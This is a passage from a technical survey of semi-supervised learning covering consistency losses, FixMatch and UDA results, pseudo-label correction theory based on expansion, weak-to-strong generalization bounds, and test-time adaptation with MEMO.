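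A confidence threshold also protects the labels' influence on training, because the stability loss skips an unlabelled image until the model's confidence in its prediction passes a set value. Few images pass early in training, so the labelled loss dominates while the model's predictions are least accurate. A threshold can't correct a model that has become confident in the same answer for every image.

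### Stronger perturbations

Early stability losses used mild perturbations such as pixel noise, flips and small shifts. Xie and colleagues replaced them with the augmentations that worked best in ordinary supervised training, and called the method Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). For photographs, they used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from an image-processing library. For text, they paraphrased each passage by translating it from English to French and back.

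The target is the model's prediction on the original input, with the gradient blocked. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the prediction on the augmented copy. UDA skips images below a confidence threshold, which was 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. It also sharpens the target by dividing the logits by 0.4 before the softmax, which turns probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into about (0.95, 0.04, 0.01).

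Results in 2019 were far better than earlier ones. UDA reached an error of 5.43% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, it raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%. On IMDb film reviews, its error with 20 labelled reviews was 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which used 25,000. The benefit was much smaller when labels were plentiful. With all the ImageNet labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images, accuracy rose only from 78.43% to 79.05%.

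### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, reduced the recipe to its essentials. For each unlabelled image, a training step runs as follows:

1. Make a weakly altered copy by flipping the image half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5%.
2. Compute the class probabilities for this copy. If the highest is below 0.95, the image contributes nothing to this step.
3. Otherwise, take the most probable class as the pseudo-label.
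4. Make a strongly altered copy with heavy random distortions, and blank out a square patch of it.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the model's prediction on the strong copy.

The unlabelled loss is the average over the batch, counting skipped images as zero. FixMatch adds it to the labelled loss with a weight of 1. Each batch has 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. If the model predicts (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for the weak copy of a photograph and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) for the strong copy, the loss for that photograph is −log 0.40, or 0.92. If the model gives the weak copy a probability of only 0.70 for cat, the loss is zero, however much the two predictions differ.

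The difference in strength between the copies was essential. When Sohn and colleagues also used strong alterations to produce the pseudo-labels, training diverged early. When they used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. The threshold mattered less, with values from 0.95 to 0.99 giving similar results. Low values reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, so it was better to have fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Unlike earlier methods, FixMatch did not need a gradual increase in λ. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the threshold already has this effect.

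They also ran older methods in the same code, with the same network and training procedure. These are the test errors on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Π-model | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Mean teacher | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| UDA | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch | 5.07% | 4.26% |

With 250 labels, UDA did noticeably worse here than the 5.43% reported in its own paper, so part of the difference between published results comes from the implementation. The large gap between the two older methods and the two newer ones is more reliable, and it supports the view that strong perturbations and confident targets account for most of the progress.

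The choice of labelled examples matters more when there are fewer of them. With one label per class, FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 49% to 85%, with a median of 64%. Sohn and colleagues then chose the ten labelled images by how typical they were of their class. Training with the most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while the least typical gave 10%, which is no better than guessing. In the graph picture, an atypical image probably has few neighbours, so its label doesn't spread far.

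Class frequencies are most useful when there are many classes and few labels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, FixMatch had an error rate of about 49% with 400 labels. Adding the class-frequency correction from ReMixMatch reduced it to 40.14%.

### Consistency without extra images

FixMatch and UDA change several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the stability loss and how much from seeing more images. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by training only on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images. They trained one network with a labelled loss on the original images and a squared-difference stability loss on seven augmented copies of each. For the other, they applied the labelled loss to the copies too, as in ordinary augmentation.

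The stability loss reached 70.56% accuracy and augmentation reached 69.40%, but this advantage depended on the weight λ. Weights of 5 and 10 worked best, while weights of 1 and 20 gave about 68.6%, worse than augmentation. Augmentation has no weight to tune, so the comparison slightly favours the stability loss.

The advantage was larger with fewer copies. With one augmented copy per image, the stability loss beat augmentation by 70.06% to 67.92%, and with fifteen copies by 70.31% to 69.30%. The advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues strengthened the augmentations by applying more random transformations to each copy in succession. With five transformations, the methods were level, and with ten, augmentation was ahead by 69.66% to 68.95%. They believe that ten transformations often changed the right answer.

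This last result seems to conflict with their theory for linear models, in which the stability loss copes better with such augmentations. In that theory, a stability loss with the best weight approaches the right answer as the number of labelled examples grows, while augmentation stays biased because it learns from wrong labels. But in the theory λ varies with the strength of the augmentation, whereas the experiment kept it at 10. A smaller weight might have removed the disadvantage.

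The stability loss also helps when unlabelled images are available. When FixMatch was trained with 10,000 labels and 5,000 unlabelled images, adding the stability loss on the labelled images raised accuracy from 67.74% to 71.24%.

### Averaging solutions that disagree

Many different networks can be stable on the unlabelled data and correct on the few labelled examples. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that training keeps moving between such networks because the gradient of the stability term stays large until the end and outweighs that of the labelled loss. This explains the late changes in predictions described earlier. Stopping at any particular step therefore picks somewhat arbitrarily among networks that are about equally accurate.

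To remedy this, they average the weights of many of these networks. The weights lie around the edge of a broad region of low error, so their average falls nearer its centre. Averaging the weights of two networks from the end of training reduced the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with the pair's mean error. Averaging their predictions instead reduced it by 0.9 points and required running both networks.

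The full method, fast-SWA, makes the networks it averages differ more from each other. It repeatedly raises and lowers the training step size and collects several sets of weights in each cycle. The averaged network has no effect on training. Fast-SWA reduced the best published error from 6.28% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a large network, and from 38.65% to 33.62% on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels and a smaller network.

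Weight averaging helped virtual adversarial training only slightly, reducing the error from 11.26% to 10.97%. Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest that virtual adversarial training may produce less varied solutions. Weight averaging has since become routine, and FixMatch's published results come from a moving average of the network's weights.

### Unlabelled data of the wrong kind

Researchers usually test semi-supervised learning by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. The unlabelled images then come from the same classes as the labelled ones, and in similar proportions. This is often untrue in practice. Someone who wants to recognise ten particular people may have only a few pictures of each, and a large collection of unlabelled faces will contain mostly strangers.

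Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. Their models had to distinguish six kinds of animal, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the experiment varied how many of these were among the six animals. When enough of the unlabelled images came from other classes, the semi-supervised methods did worse than a network trained on the labelled images alone. A likely reason is that these methods push the model towards a stable or confident answer on every image, even when the image shows a truck and none of the six answers is right. Oliver and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the mismatched data, so careful tuning might reduce the loss in accuracy.

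Unlabelled images from unknown classes aren't always harmful. STL-10, a set of photographs with 100,000 unlabelled images, includes some from classes outside the ten to be learned, and FixMatch still reached an error of 5.17% on it with 1,000 labels. Athiwaratkun and colleagues added unlabelled images from the web to the full labelled CIFAR-100 training set. With so many labels, irrelevant images did little harm, as half a million random images gave an error of 21.04%, compared with 20.98% for 237,000 images chosen to match the CIFAR-100 classes.

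One precaution is to filter the unlabelled data. Xie and colleagues train a model on the labelled data, rank the outside images by its confidence for each class, and keep those at the top. This removes many irrelevant images, but it lets through any that the first model confidently misclassifies. (An attacker who can add unlabelled images can also cause such errors deliberately.)

Different class frequencies cause trouble even when every image belongs to a known class. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, analyse a model with one input value and two classes, each normally distributed. Suppose the class means are two standard deviations apart and the classifier is perfectly calibrated for equal frequencies, but 90% of the unlabelled inputs belong to the common class. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, their formula gives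 the following:

| Pseudo-label | Share of all unlabelled inputs | Share of these pseudo-labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common class | 28.7% | 0.2% |
| Rare class | 3.8% | 16% |

The rare class gets few pseudo-labels, and one in six of them is wrong despite the high threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but leave even fewer examples of the rare class.

The class-frequency constraint can make this worse because it assumes that the unlabelled data has the same class proportions as the labelled data. In the earlier example, it changed a prediction from cat to dog because the model was predicting cat 60% of the time. If 60% of the unlabelled photographs do show cats, the correction pushes the model away from a sensible prediction.

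Later methods try to estimate the class proportions in the unlabelled data, but an inaccurate classifier produces inaccurate estimates. Tian and colleagues instead add a second classifier on top of the same network and train it on more pseudo-labels from the rarer classes, accepting that some will be wrong. They rely on theoretical results that show consistency training can correct a limited number of bad pseudo-labels. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) takes its training signal from structure shared between examples, which makes it less dependent on individual pseudo-labels.

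### Starting from a pretrained model

Even before large pretrained models became common, there were signs that papers overstated the value of unlabelled data. Laine and Aila had reported that the Π-model reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the labels-only network as much as the semi-supervised ones, the Π-model reduced the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. The best semi-supervised method they tested reached 13.13%. A network they trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and then fine-tuned on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels reached 12.09% without any unlabelled images, and 12.91% when they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. The same approach did not work convincingly on house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

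Progress on the old benchmarks has since slowed, partly because there is little room left for improvement. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) lists FixMatch at 95.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and the best method it lists, from 2025, at 96.88%. The more important question now is whether unlabelled data still helps a model that has already been trained on millions of images.

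*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared semi-supervised methods with CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without labelled examples by comparing it with the names of the classes. On ImageNet, FixMatch reached 71.46% accuracy with 10% of the labels, while a lightly adjusted CLIP reached 74.03% with 2%. The gap was wider when the unlabelled data contained unknown classes. In that setting, on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the best semi-supervised method reached 82.20%, while CLIP reached 98.80% with no labels.

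FixMatch remained ahead on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, by 95.74% to 93.90% with 4,000 labels. CLIP's accuracy drops sharply on such small images. These comparisons involve different networks and very different amounts of earlier training, so they show which option a practitioner should try first but don't isolate the effect of the unlabelled data.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, make the fairer comparison by starting every method from the same pretrained model, either CLIP or DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They chose six tasks that these models find hard, including satellite images, eye scans and counting objects, and used two numbers of labels for each. To adapt the models, they used LoRA and AdaptFormer, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones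 fixed. The average accuracies were:

| Starting point | Labels only | FixMatch | Self-training | Self-training with combined pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch was worse on average than using the labels alone in all four cases, but results varied widely between tasks. With CLIP and LoRA, FixMatch raised accuracy on satellite images with two labels per class from 72.1% to 77.4%. With DINOv2 and LoRA, it lowered accuracy on a depth task using driving images from 71.7% to 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings without using extra labels. This is realistic, but the chosen settings were on average 2.6 points short of the best available. That gap could explain the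 small deficits with CLIP but hardly the larger ones with DINOv2.

Unlabelled data did help in the last column, where Zhang and colleagues adapted both pretrained models with both methods, had the four resulting models vote on each unlabelled image, and trained a fresh copy on the vote shares. This method relies on agreement between different models rather than between perturbed copies. Some of its gain comes from the knowledge in the second pretrained model. With votes from only one pretrained model, the averages were between 56.7% and 59.7%, still higher than with labels alone in every case.

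One possible reason for FixMatch's poor results is that the model already learned to ignore many harmless changes during pretraining. Kage and colleagues point out that self-supervised learning, the kind of training behind DINOv2, is typically itself a form of consistency training. Adding another stability loss therefore has less benefit and can still reinforce wrong pseudo-labels.

Recent work therefore focuses on the quality of the pseudo-labels. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) takes them from a large pretrained model and treats them as potentially unreliable. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) adapts a pretrained robot-control model with 7 billion weights, using labels for only 10% of the recorded movements. Training on the model's own predicted actions for the rest gave a success rate of 83.2%. The full method filters out predictions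 that don't fit the scene and instruction, that the robot can't carry out, or that are inconsistent over time. It reached 87.9%, 6.9 points more than LoRA fine-tuning on the labeled movements alone.

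## When stable predictions must be accurate

Suppose a model answers "cat" for one perturbed copy of a photograph and "dog" for another. If the perturbations left the right answer unchanged, the model is wrong on at least one of the copies, whatever the photograph shows. Write e₁ and e₂ for the model's error rates on the first and second copies across many inputs, and D for the share of inputs on which its two predictions differ. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so

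e₁ + e₂ ≥ D

and the average error is at least D/2. A model that gives different answers on 30% of pairs has an average error of at least 15%.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use similar reasoning on tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Each inconsistency shows that there is a mistake, but not which of the two answers is wrong.

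For two classes, the bound can be made slightly sharper. Let eₓ be the chance that the model misclassifies a random copy of input x. Two independently drawn copies then get different predictions with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaging over inputs gives limits on the error e in terms of the disagreement rate d:

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2

Madani, Pennock and Flake derived this in *Co-Validation* for two models trained on separate samples, but the same algebra applies to two copies of one input. If the disagreement d is 0.18, the error lies between 0.10 and 0.90. The range is symmetric because swapping the two class names turns an error of e into 1 − e but leaves d unchanged.

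### Why there is no upper bound

When the disagreement is zero, the formula allows any error from 0 to 1. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) gives the corresponding range for the disagreement between two trained models, from zero to twice the test error.

The graph picture from the previous section shows how a perfectly stable model can have almost any error rate. If perturbations connect the inputs into ten separate groups of equal size, a classifier with an inconsistency rate of zero must give one answer within each group. That answer can be right or wrong, so the classifier's error can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

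Stable predictions can be wrong even when a learner does well on the labelled examples. Madani and colleagues point out that a learner can memorise its training labels and give a constant answer everywhere else. An upper bound on the error requires an assumption about how perturbations connect the inputs of each class.

### Expansion and separation

Wei and colleagues state such an assumption precisely. For each input x, let B(x) be the set of allowed copies, meaning every point within a small distance r of some augmented version of x. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets of allowed copies overlap. For example, two photographs of a cat in slightly different positions are neighbours if shifting each one can produce nearly the same image. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

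Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a also satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

With a = 1/2 and c = 1.5, for instance, any group containing 20% of the cats has a neighbourhood containing at least 30% of them. The neighbourhood of that larger group contains at least 45%, and the next neighbourhood contains at least 67.5%. In a class with this property, perturbations connect every small group to examples outside it.

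Small sets tend to expand by a larger factor than big ones. If a set is a cube with sides of length l, and its neighbourhood is a cube with sides of length l + 1, the factor is (1 + 1/l)³. This is 8 for l = 1 but only 1.33 for l = 10. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (2023) therefore lets c depend on the size of the set.

The other condition, separation, requires the true labelling to have an inconsistency rate below a small number μ. This rate is the share of inputs that have an allowed perturbed copy in a different class.

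Both conditions concern every input that could occur, not just those in the training set. So does the classifier's own inconsistency rate, R.

### A guarantee without labels

Wei and colleagues' first theorem uses no labels at all. It requires expansion with a = 1/2 and some c above 1. Training chooses the classifier with the lowest inconsistency rate R, subject to the constraint that each predicted class covers a share of inputs greater than max{2/(c−1), 2} · R. This rules out a classifier that always answers "cat", because its other classes cover no inputs. The smallest true class must also have a share above max{2/(c−1), 2} · μ. Under these conditions, the classifier's error, after the best renaming of its classes, is at most

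max{c/(c−1), 2} · μ

With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.01, every true class must make up more than 4% of the inputs, and the error is at most 3%. With c = 2, both figures fall to 2%, and a larger c does not improve them further.

The proof shows that a stable classifier cannot split a class without paying for it in inconsistency. Suppose it calls most cats "cat", and let U be the minority to which it stably gives another name. For c between 1 and 2, expansion means that U has neighbours among the remaining cats with a total share of at least (c − 1)P(U). Each of these neighbours has an allowed copy in common with a cat in U, and the classifier gives that copy the wrong name. If it were stable on the neighbour too, it would give the neighbour the same wrong name, and the neighbour would already be in U. The classifier must therefore be inconsistent on all these neighbours, which gives

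P(U) ≤ R/(c − 1)

The classifier may also mislabel the inconsistent inputs, which adds at most R to the error. The total error is therefore at most R/(c − 1) + R = cR/(c − 1). The true labelling meets the constraint and has an inconsistency rate below μ, so the lowest rate among classifiers that meet the constraint is also below μ.

A few labels can then supply the class names. Ghosh and Thiery argue that the stability loss has to include the labelled inputs, because this is how information spreads from them to the unlabelled ones. They averaged the loss over the two groups separately, because averaging over all inputs together let the far more numerous unlabelled inputs outweigh the labelled ones and gave worse results.

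### Correcting pseudo-labels

With pseudo-labels, the class names are known from the start, but some of the labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues' second theorem shows when a new classifier must be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it was trained on. The pseudo-labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class. Expansion must hold with c above 3, but only for sets that make up no more of their class than the highest error rate in any class. The formulas cap c at one divided by that error rate, because a neighbourhood cannot be larger than the whole class.

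Training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, much like the semi-supervised losses in the previous section:

(c+1)/(c−1) · (disagreement with the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c−1) · R

The resulting classifier's error is at most

2/(c−1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c−1) · μ

Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong on 20% of every class, c is 5 and μ is 0.01. The first term is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, the second is 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025, and the bound is 0.125. So the new classifier is wrong on at most 12.5% of inputs. The bound depends strongly on c:

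| Pseudo-label error in every class | c | Bound on the new error when μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.230 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.160 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.044 |

At c = 3, the first factor is 1, so the bound is the pseudo-label error plus 3μ. Even if perturbations never cross classes, this bound is no lower than the pseudo-label error, which is why the theorem requires a larger c.

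The proof relies on correctly labelled neighbours outnumbering the mistakes that a classifier keeps. Take 1,000 cats, 200 of which have the pseudo-label "dog", and let c be 5. Suppose a perfectly stable classifier corrects 140 of these mistakes and keeps the other 60. By expansion, the 60 cats have a neighbourhood of at least 300. At most 200 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 100 have correct ones. Because the classifier is stable, it must label those 100 cats "dog" too. It now differs from the pseudo-labels on at least 240 cats, including the 140 it corrected and the 100 it newly got wrong. The true labels differ from the pseudo-labels on only 200, so they fit the pseudo-labels better.

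The two are equal when the classifier keeps 50 mistakes. Those 50 cats have at least 250 neighbours, at least 50 of which have correct pseudo-labels, and the total disagreement is 150 + 50 = 200. The classifier can then be wrong on 100 cats in all, which gives the 0.10 in the worked example.

A high error rate in one class can weaken the bound even if the average error rate stays the same. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of one class and 30% of another equally common class, the average is still 20%, but c can be at most 3.33. With μ = 0.01, the bound is then 0.20, no better than the pseudo-labels' average error. Even when the error rate is 20% in every class, c = 5 is a demanding condition, because it requires any fifth of a class to have the entire class as its neighbourhood.

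### An example with Gaussian classes

Wei and colleagues illustrate the conditions with classes that each follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1/√d in every direction. The allowed copies of an input lie within half a standard deviation of it, so two inputs are neighbours if they are at most one standard deviation apart.

Among all sets containing a given share p of such a class, the one with the smallest neighbourhood is a half-space, the part of the class on one side of a flat boundary. Moving the boundary outwards by one standard deviation increases the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

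| Share of the class in the set | Smallest possible share in its neighbourhood | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 9.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.389 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 1.7 |

The factor never falls below 1.5 for sets of up to half the class, which is enough for the theorem without labels.

In 10,000 dimensions, one standard deviation is 0.01, but two random examples of the same class are typically about 1.41 apart, so no two training examples are likely to be neighbours. The class centres can be only a few hundredths apart, so examples from different classes are hardly further apart than examples from the same class. Grouping the training examples by distance would therefore fail, even though their distribution satisfies both conditions.

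A neural network can still succeed because its predictions on training inputs constrain its predictions on inputs between them. Wei and colleagues bound the true inconsistency rate by the sum of two terms. The first is the share of training inputs on which a small change inside the network can alter the prediction. The second grows with the size of the weights and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs. Quadrupling the unlabelled data therefore halves the second term if the weights stay the same size.

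The example also shows that the theorem favours perturbations of intermediate strength. Consider two equally common classes with centres six standard deviations apart, and pseudo-labels that are wrong on 16% of each class. Applying the formulas to three sizes of perturbation gives approximately:

| Radius of the allowed copies, in standard deviations | c | μ | Bound on the new error |
|---|---|---|---|
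| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.006 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.023 | 0.131 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.067 | 0.222 |

Only the middle radius guarantees an improvement over 16%. At the smallest radius, the mistakes have too few correct neighbours, and at the largest, too many inputs have copies on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Perturbations that cross classes

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, which breaks the separation condition. If the ten digits are equally common and this rotation is allowed, the correct label changes for every 6 and 9, so μ is above 0.2. The theorem for learning without labels would then require every digit to make up more than 40% of the data, which is impossible.

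Pseudo-labels don't solve the problem. With c = 5, the term for class crossings alone is above 0.5. Rarer crossings make this term proportionately smaller, with each percentage point in μ adding 2.5 points to the bound.

### Mistakes with no correct neighbours

Expansion fails if the pseudo-labels are wrong on a whole group of inputs that is isolated from the rest of its class. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cats are hairless, that all 50 have the pseudo-label "dog", and that perturbations connect hairless cats only to one another. The group's neighbourhood is the group itself, so its expansion factor is 1.

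Suppose all 50 hairless cats in a dataset have the pseudo-label "dog". A classifier that predicts "dog" for all of them is perfectly stable on the group and agrees with every pseudo-label. Correcting these predictions would make it no more stable and would add 50 disagreements with the pseudo-labels, so training favours the mistake. If the 50 mistakes were instead scattered among ordinary cats, they would have many correctly labelled neighbours, and training could remove them.

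More unlabelled data would not help either. If the hairless animals really were dogs, the images, the pseudo-labels and the inconsistency rate would all be the same. Only outside information, such as a label for one hairless cat, can distinguish the two cases. (How often such stable errors occur in practice is the subject of a later section.)

A weaker form of the theorem allows small, isolated pockets of mistakes but gives a weaker guarantee. It requires expansion only for sets of pseudo-label mistakes that make up more than a share q of all inputs, meaning that correctly pseudo-labelled neighbours of the same true class must outweigh each such set. If the classifier fits the pseudo-labels as well as the true labels do, and the neighbours outweigh the mistakes by enough to cover the inputs on which it is inconsistent, its error is at most 2(q + R).

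### How far anyone has checked

Checking expansion exactly is impractical because the condition covers every small subset of a class. Even for a finite graph, checking all the subsets is coNP-complete, and no efficient general algorithm is known. A training set is also too sparse to show which inputs are neighbours.

Wei and colleagues avoided the sparsity by using BigGAN, a network that can generate any number of images. They trained a classifier on generated images from ten broad categories, such as dogs, birds and trucks, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. They then took other generated images and searched for similar ones that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the starting images, they found a misclassified image that differed by only about 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

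The mistakes made up 6.26% of the images, so their neighbourhood was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes. This is just above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires, but it was measured for only one set. The theorem also requires every smaller set of mistakes to expand, and a single isolated group could have a much lower factor.

The same experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Wei and colleagues trained a new classifier on the first one's pseudo-labels, using virtual adversarial training as the stability loss, and accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%. Excluding mistakes almost identical to their starting image, the new classifier corrected 67% of the first classifier's mistakes that the search had found. It corrected a mistake more often when the starting image was closer to it, as one would expect from the proof.

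They also tested the parts of their objective on real images by moving classifiers from one dataset to another. The table shows accuracy on the new dataset for three of the six dataset pairs. MNIST-M contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Training on the new dataset | MNIST to SVHN | MNIST to MNIST-M | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
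| Pseudo-labels | 38.3% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Pseudo-labels and stability loss | 41.7% | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Pseudo-labels, stability loss and further terms | 46.8% | 93.8% | 67.0% |
| Stability loss and further terms, without pseudo-labels | 20.6% | 28.9% | 67.6% |

The additional terms strengthen stability inside the network and encourage confident predictions. Without pseudo-labels, the method did worse than a model with no training on the new dataset for five of the six pairs, even though it still used the labelled images from the old one. Stability evidently had to be combined with pseudo-labels for the new data. Each figure is the best accuracy reached during a single training run, so the absolute numbers are somewhat inflated.

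Other results cast doubt on whether real augmentations connect photographs well enough. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to copies of one image and different representations to copies of different images. The paper's experiments and theory suggest that copies of different images overlap too little in practice to explain the method's success. Expansion could still hold, because it concerns all possible photographs and allows a small extra distance r around each copy.

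Part of the explanation may lie in the model. In an artificial example where copies of different inputs never overlap, Saunshi and colleagues compared several representations, using each one to predict the true class:

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be perfect | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Learned by a small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
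| Learned by a linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The loss can't distinguish the perfect representation from the useless one. The linear model has the highest loss but is almost perfectly accurate, because its simple form prevents it from reaching the useless solutions. A guarantee based only on the data and the loss would not account for this restriction.

Researchers still assume expansion. *COSMOS* (2026) does so in the theoretical analysis of its method, which trains separate models that communicate only through pseudo-labels.

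### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends the theory to a strong student that learns from a weaker teacher, and takes the student's form into account. In the paper's example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

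A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts text into vectors, has more trouble isolating those two words and may instead learn what positive reviews have in common. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for sets that a possible student's right or wrong answers could produce, rather than for every small set.

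Lang and colleagues also relax the demand for stability. Wei and colleagues count an input as inconsistent if even one allowed perturbation changes the prediction, so a classifier with an adversarial example near every input has an inconsistency rate of 100%. Lang and colleagues require only that the student agree with itself on most neighbours of most inputs. If its predictions differ on 1% of random neighbouring pairs, at most 10% of inputs can have a different prediction from more than 10% of their neighbours. This weaker requirement needs a more robust form of expansion, in which neighbourhoods stay large even after a small share of their connections is removed.

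For inputs of one true class that have a teacher label, let α be the teacher's error, s the share on which student and teacher disagree, and u the share on which the student is unstable. Here c compares two shares. Any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that a student could get right must have neighbours among the teacher's mistakes, and their share of those mistakes must be more than c times the set's share of the correctly labelled inputs. If s and u are small enough, the student's error is at most

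2α/(1 − 2α) · u + s + α(1 − 3c/2)

If α = 0.20, s = 0.15, u = 0.02 and c = 0.8, the three terms are 0.013, 0.15 and −0.04, and their sum gives a bound of 0.123. Without expansion, the best general bound is s + α, or 0.35.

To measure expansion on the IMDb film reviews, Lang and colleagues used language models to write paraphrases that served as neighbours. They trained many students on different samples and took the lowest expansion they found. For reviews that the rule labelled, the results were:

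| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. They correctly distinguish the negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, from the positive ones, where it did slightly worse. A related theorem covers reviews that the rule left unlabelled. For those reviews, the bounds were 37% for negative and 33% for positive reviews, and the actual errors were 16% and 29%.

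This is the most direct check of expansion among these studies, but it covers only one task and one kind of student. The search may have missed the set with the lowest expansion, in which case the true bounds would be weaker. The check also requires correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes, so it can test the theory but can't certify a model when no labels exist.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) identifies a property of the data that can produce this kind of expansion. Some inputs contain an easy pattern that the weak model can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can learn, and some contain both. The weak model labels the inputs with both patterns fairly accurately, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from these labeled examples. It can then classify inputs that contain only the hard pattern,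 on which the weak model is unreliable.

In artificial data with very few of these overlapping inputs, the strong model learned the hard pattern poorly and could do worse on the easy one. As the share of overlapping inputs grew, the strong model's accuracy rose sharply and approached that of a strong model trained on true labels. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting unlabelled data from sources that contain many such inputs. Their method for finding them first sets aside the inputs on which the weak model has low confidence, which probably contain only the hard pattern. It then picks out the remaining inputs that most resemble those set aside.

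## Adapting a model to unlabelled test inputs

A model trained on sharp photographs may have to classify blurred or snow-covered ones after deployment, and its accuracy then drops. Labelling the new images and retraining takes time, and the model has to give answers in the meantime. Whoever runs it may not have the original training data either, because the developer kept it back for reasons of privacy, profit or bandwidth. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. The anchor is the trained model itself. (Some researchers also update language models on test questions, with agreement as the reward, which a later section covers.)

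### One image at a time

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt a classifier to each test image separately. For an image x, the procedure is:

1. Make B randomly altered copies x₁, …, x_B.
2. Compute the class probabilities for each copy and average them, which gives p̄ = (1/B) Σᵢ f(xᵢ).
3. Compute the marginal entropy H(p̄) and take one gradient step to reduce it, adjusting all the network's weights.
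4. Classify the original image x with the adjusted network.
5. Restore the old weights before the next image.

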